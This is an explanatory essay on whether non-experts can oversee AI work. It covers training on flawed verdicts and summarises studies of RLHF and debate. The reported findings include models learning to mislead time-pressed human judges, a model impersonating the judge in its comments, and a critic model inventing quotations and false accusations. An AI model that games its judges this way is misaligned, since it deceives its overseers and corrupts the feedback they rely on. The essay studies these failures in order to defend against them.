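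Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate the parts of alignment research that resemble ordinary science. People have a good record of evaluating biology and physics, and the AI systems would only have to match the best human researchers, so their work would be easier to judge than a superintelligence's. He is less confident about conceptual research, where experts still disagree about which existing work is good.

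People who evaluate a colleague's work usually have reason to think the colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right, and this makes up for a lot that they can't check. Carlsmith suggests looking for similar evidence about AI systems by studying how they behave as tasks get harder. For example, if people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they could train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on level 3.

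One critic answered that the system might have learned to produce work that looks good to people. On levels 1 and 2, people can tell whether work is right, so such a system would get the same test result as one that had learned to be right. The two systems would differ only on level 3. Carlsmith himself warns that a system deliberately hiding its aims could pass such a test, but the critic's point applies to a system that isn't hiding anything.

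Another critic thinks Carlsmith underrates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. The critic looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both. The critic believes the lower figure measures how fast the chemical clears from the gap between cells, and that whoever calculated it assumed reabsorption was what cleared it. The critic thinks most of the chemical drifts away instead. The assumption was probably so natural that nobody noticed making it.

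Carlsmith agreed that spotting this takes conceptual thought, but replied that once an AI system proposes the explanation, people can design an experiment to test it. That reply works when the system finds a mistake in a paper, since a researcher can usually check it. The critic pointed out that it doesn't work when the system reports that the paper overlooks nothing, because the researcher then has nothing to check. An overseer reading an answer about a drug has the same problem, since nothing in the answer shows that a sentence is missing.

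Carlsmith also takes some comfort from commercial incentives, because companies in many industries need to evaluate work they can't easily measure. A third critic doubts that they need to. An investor could give an AI system $100,000 and promise to reward it only after it had turned that into $1 billion and a year of legal and financial checks had found nothing wrong. The investor wouldn't have to judge any of the system's business decisions. If most of the economy can wait for results like this, industry may make a lot of money from AI without learning how to evaluate research whose results nobody can wait for.

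### Could overseers learn to talk like experts?

If documents leave out too much, overseers might learn from the experts in person. They could aim for *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in a field's language and judgements without the ability to do its research. Collins acquired it among gravitational-wave physicists. It includes some of what rubrics leave out, such as which papers specialists ignore and which small omission would make them suspicious.

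Some overseers could realistically learn this way, through regular contact with specialists. A health editor who covered only kidney disease and spoke with the same few pharmacists every week might, after some years, notice that an answer lacks the warning they always mention. A company that employs people full-time to oversee AI systems in one field could set aside time for them to talk with specialists. But Collins had been among the physicists for decades when he passed his test, and most people who approve an AI system's work deal with a new subject every day.

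Learning by spending time among experts also requires that the experts agree on enough to teach. The TASTE researchers do safety research themselves, but at first they agreed about proposals no more often than chance. An outsider who spent years among them might therefore learn their vocabulary and their disagreements without learning which proposals are good.

If AI systems open up a field in which no people work, the overseer could discuss it only with those systems. The overseer could still learn a lot, since a patient tutor can explain a field's terms and ways of thinking better than most busy specialists. But the overseer would be learning what a good answer looks like from the same systems whose answers they need to check.

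## Training a model on a non-expert's verdicts

A health editor who is right about most answers can usefully decide which ones to publish. Training a model on the editor's verdicts is riskier, because training pushes the model toward whatever answers the editor approves, including wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers the drug question in five ways, and the editor scores each answer out of ten:

| Kind of answer | Share of the model's answers | True quality | Editor's score |
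|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, with a plain warning about kidneys | 40% | 9 | 7 |
| Right dose, buried in caveats | 30% | 8 | 5 |
| No dose, only advice to see a doctor | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong dose, in an answer that contradicts itself | 9% | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong dose, stated confidently with three citations | 1% | 1 | 9 |

When the editor compares two randomly drawn answers of different kinds, they will prefer the better one about 97% of the time. They choose wrongly only when one of the answers is of the rare last kind.

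Suppose the developers generate several answers and keep the one the editor scores highest. Keeping the best of ten raises the average true quality from 7.0 to 8.2. Keeping the best of 100 lowers it to 3.9, because 63% of batches that size contain at least one confident wrong answer, which the editor scores above all the others. With the best of 500, true quality falls to about 1.1, while the editor's average score rises from 5.1 to 9.0.

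Developers usually train models by *reinforcement learning*, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The effect is similar to picking the highest-scoring of many answers from the original model. But reinforcement learning can go further, because each round starts from the adjusted model and may reach answers that the original would almost never have written. When a model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring, researchers call it *reward hacking*, and judge hacking is one form of it.

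Training can turn a small bias in people's verdicts into a large change in a model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Suppose a debater wins 50% of its debates without a trick and 58.6% with one, and each round of training copies each behaviour in proportion to how often it wins. A debater that first uses the trick in 1% of debates will use it in more than half after 30 rounds.

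### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided some of the first evidence that ordinary training can teach models to mislead human judges. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models that are small by today's standards. The models learned either to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or to write a short program.

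The reward came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the passages, one was trained on ratings from readers with no time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. People with little time then judged the models' work from before and after training. Thirty-five paid readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

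| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, readers' ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers barely more correct. But the trained models invented more believable statistics and stopped contradicting themselves, so readers lost an easy way to catch wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

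The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models were correct more often, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

These evaluators mainly lacked time, and someone who lacks background knowledge may be even easier to exploit. Wen and colleagues also warn that developers might not notice the problem, because a developer who spot-checks a few answers can be fooled in the same way.

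### Whether a critic improves the verdicts

One response is to give the judge a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether this makes a weaker AI judge's verdicts more accurate. They measured how good the verdicts would be as rewards but, despite the title, didn't train any models.

A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model then acted as the critic, writing a critique that agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was *open consultancy*, in which the first model argues for its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than forcing the model to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with known answers that the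 judge couldn't see.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by averaging its F1 on correct answers with its F1 on incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

| Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
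| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's approval rate for incorrect answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. Approving an incorrect answer is the most important error to reduce, because rewarding it teaches the model to give more like it.

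The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge started summarising the critic's opinion instead of checking it. It had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer who needs one verdict per answer could therefore use a single critique and skip the rest of the debate.

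*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a summary that the team rewrote in June after adding mathematics problems, says that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. That capability involves more than how many problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and five pairings are too few to say exactly what a judge needs.

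### Training through debate

A judge that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate once a model has practised against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) by training models through debate. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts replace human ratings.

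Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model solved slightly fewer than the judge at first, but soon solved more.

In the baseline, the model (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised Alice's solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight separate verdicts each time. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching it.

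Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate made up about 45% of the difference between the baseline and the answer key. After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. On a task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding that decline matters more than the two extra points of peak accuracy.

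The baseline model learned to add comments that posed as the judge or as Bob, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The comparison isn't perfect. To keep debate training stable, the team adjusted the model a quarter as strongly at each step, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to find a judge's weaknesses. But later versions of Alice and Bob had mostly stopped improving against each other by the time accuracy levelled off, which suggests the stability isn't only due to slow training. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stayed below that of the answer-key run.

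### What the critic learned

Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. He was told to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded for persuading the judge to reject them. Early in training he often admitted that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about a problem's wording.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob started inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice give a rebuttal helped this weaker judge, although it hadn't helped the stronger one. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing, since a judge that can check a critique itself has less need of a reply.

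Bob's critiques also had a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training with debate probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. A drawback of the limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge.

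Honest persuasion was hard to learn, too. Bob learned to judge solutions reasonably well when the researchers used the answer key to reward him for correct judgments, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent for him to learn from. So a critic that knows the answer may still be unable to convince a judge of it.

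Kenton and colleagues suggest that judge hacking spreads so easily because a trick that fools the judge may work on nearly every problem, while a mathematical technique may help with only a few. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a flaw in the judge more easily than it can teach mathematics.

They are also cautious about treating their AI judge as a stand-in for a person. The judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training, whereas a person overseeing a much more capable AI system might make quite different mistakes. But companies may use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the experiment would be fairly realistic. Carro and colleagues, who found that debate corrected people more reliably than it did weaker AI judges, are wary of fully automated training for high-stakes uses.

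### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Most theories of debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to any argument. In training, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) works out how hard this learning can be.

In each round of their model, the debaters receive a yes-or-no question, and one of them predicts the answer. Both then present arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. A false prediction counts as a mistake by the debaters, who never see the true answer. The *debate learning dimension*, d, is the lowest limit on mistakes that debaters can guarantee if they cooperate, follow a fixed strategy and have a judge who never errs.

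For example, suppose every round asks whether a drug damages the liver, and there are 20 studies. If the drug is harmful, exactly one study proves it, and the judge will say yes whenever a debater presents that study. If the drug is harmless, the judge always says no. Each of the two debaters can present one study per round, so they may need ten rounds to try all 20. Until they know the answer, they predict "yes" and "no" in alternate rounds, so they make at most five mistakes. No fixed strategy can guarantee fewer, so d is 5.

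Now suppose the judge may wrongly say no in up to k rounds, with k = 3. The debaters can no longer dismiss a study after one rejection. To be certain, they have to present each study four times, which takes 40 rounds and can lead to 20 mistakes, or d(k + 1). A cleverer strategy can't help much. Lechner and colleagues' proof implies that the judge's errors can be timed so that any strategy averages nearly 15 mistakes, or about dk.

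A learner who hears the true answer after each round has a much easier task, even if up to three of the reports are false. They can go with the majority of reports so far and will be wrong at most seven times. With 200 studies, d would be 50 and the debaters' strategy could lead to 200 mistakes, but this learner would still make at most seven.

This gap appears more generally. In ordinary online learning, where the learner hears an answer after every round, good strategies make about

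k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes. L measures how hard the problem is, much as d does for debate, and O(...) means that the remaining terms grow no faster than the expression in brackets. When k is large, those terms matter little. For debate, Lechner and colleagues prove that some problems force every strategy to make a number of mistakes proportional to dk. They also give a strategy that averages at most 16dk on any problem with a finite d.

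If the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds, an ordinary learner's error rate will settle near 1%, but on the worst kind of problem with d = 20, the debaters could be wrong about 20% of the time. Real training might go much better, since the judge's errors may not fall where they do the most damage. But the model assumes that the debaters are trying to find the truth and are misled by bad verdicts. It leaves out debaters that benefit from the judge's errors and look for more of them.

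Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem on which opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers look more closely at training AI systems to cooperate. In their model, however, both debaters want to find the right answer. If two real systems preferred to mislead the judge, cooperating would make that easier.

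Lechner and colleagues also argue that an AI system's advantage over people may lie more in what it has learned than in how much it can compute. In the original theory of debate, AI systems could solve problems that would take people an astronomical number of steps. The researchers doubt that AI systems will be able to solve the hardest cases of such problems. The program AlphaFold, for example, probably succeeds at predicting protein shapes because it has learned regularities in natural proteins.

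This fits the health editor's situation well, because the editor lacks knowledge of pharmacology rather than computing power. It also makes oversight harder, because a system may not be able to explain what it has learned in an argument.

### Defences

A varied jury could make hacking harder, but more intense training can overcome this protection. Suppose that each of three judges is fooled by 1% of the model's answers, and that their mistakes are independent. Then only about 0.03% of answers fool at least two judges. If developers keep the best of 100 answers, the chance that at least one of the 100 fools the jury is about 3%, compared with 63% for a single judge. With 10,000 answers, the jury's figure rises to about 95%.

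Repeated verdicts from one model are no substitute for variety. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts on every solution, but Alice still won approval by impersonating the judge.

Limits on debaters are easy to add and worked in the DeepMind experiment, but each limit blocks only a weakness that somebody has already noticed. Developers set a word limit because they saw the critiques getting longer. They might not notice a trick that looks like good reasoning. Some plausible restrictions backfired. When the team had Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better also led to faster hacking.

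A third defence is to collect fewer verdicts and spend more time on each. Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of judging, enough for 30,000 two-minute verdicts or 500 two-hour ones. If the quick verdicts are wrong 10% of the time and the slow ones 1%, the first set contains 3,000 misjudged answers and the second contains five. Going by Lechner and colleagues' result, that difference could matter even more when a model learns through debate.

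Having too few verdicts causes a different problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their problems, using the answer key for rewards, it learned those problems faster but did worse on new ones, even though every reward was correct. More time doesn't supply missing background, and the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study did no better than if they had copied the AI system's answers. A non-expert would probably do better to spend the extra money on a specialist or on an experiment that settles the question.

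Developers could also combine the two, training on non-experts' cheap verdicts and using specialists' more expensive ones to detect when the cheap ones stop working. If specialists checked 400 random answers early in training and another 400 later, they would usually detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65%. The developers could then go back to the earlier version of the model. This only works if the later answers don't fool the specialists as well.
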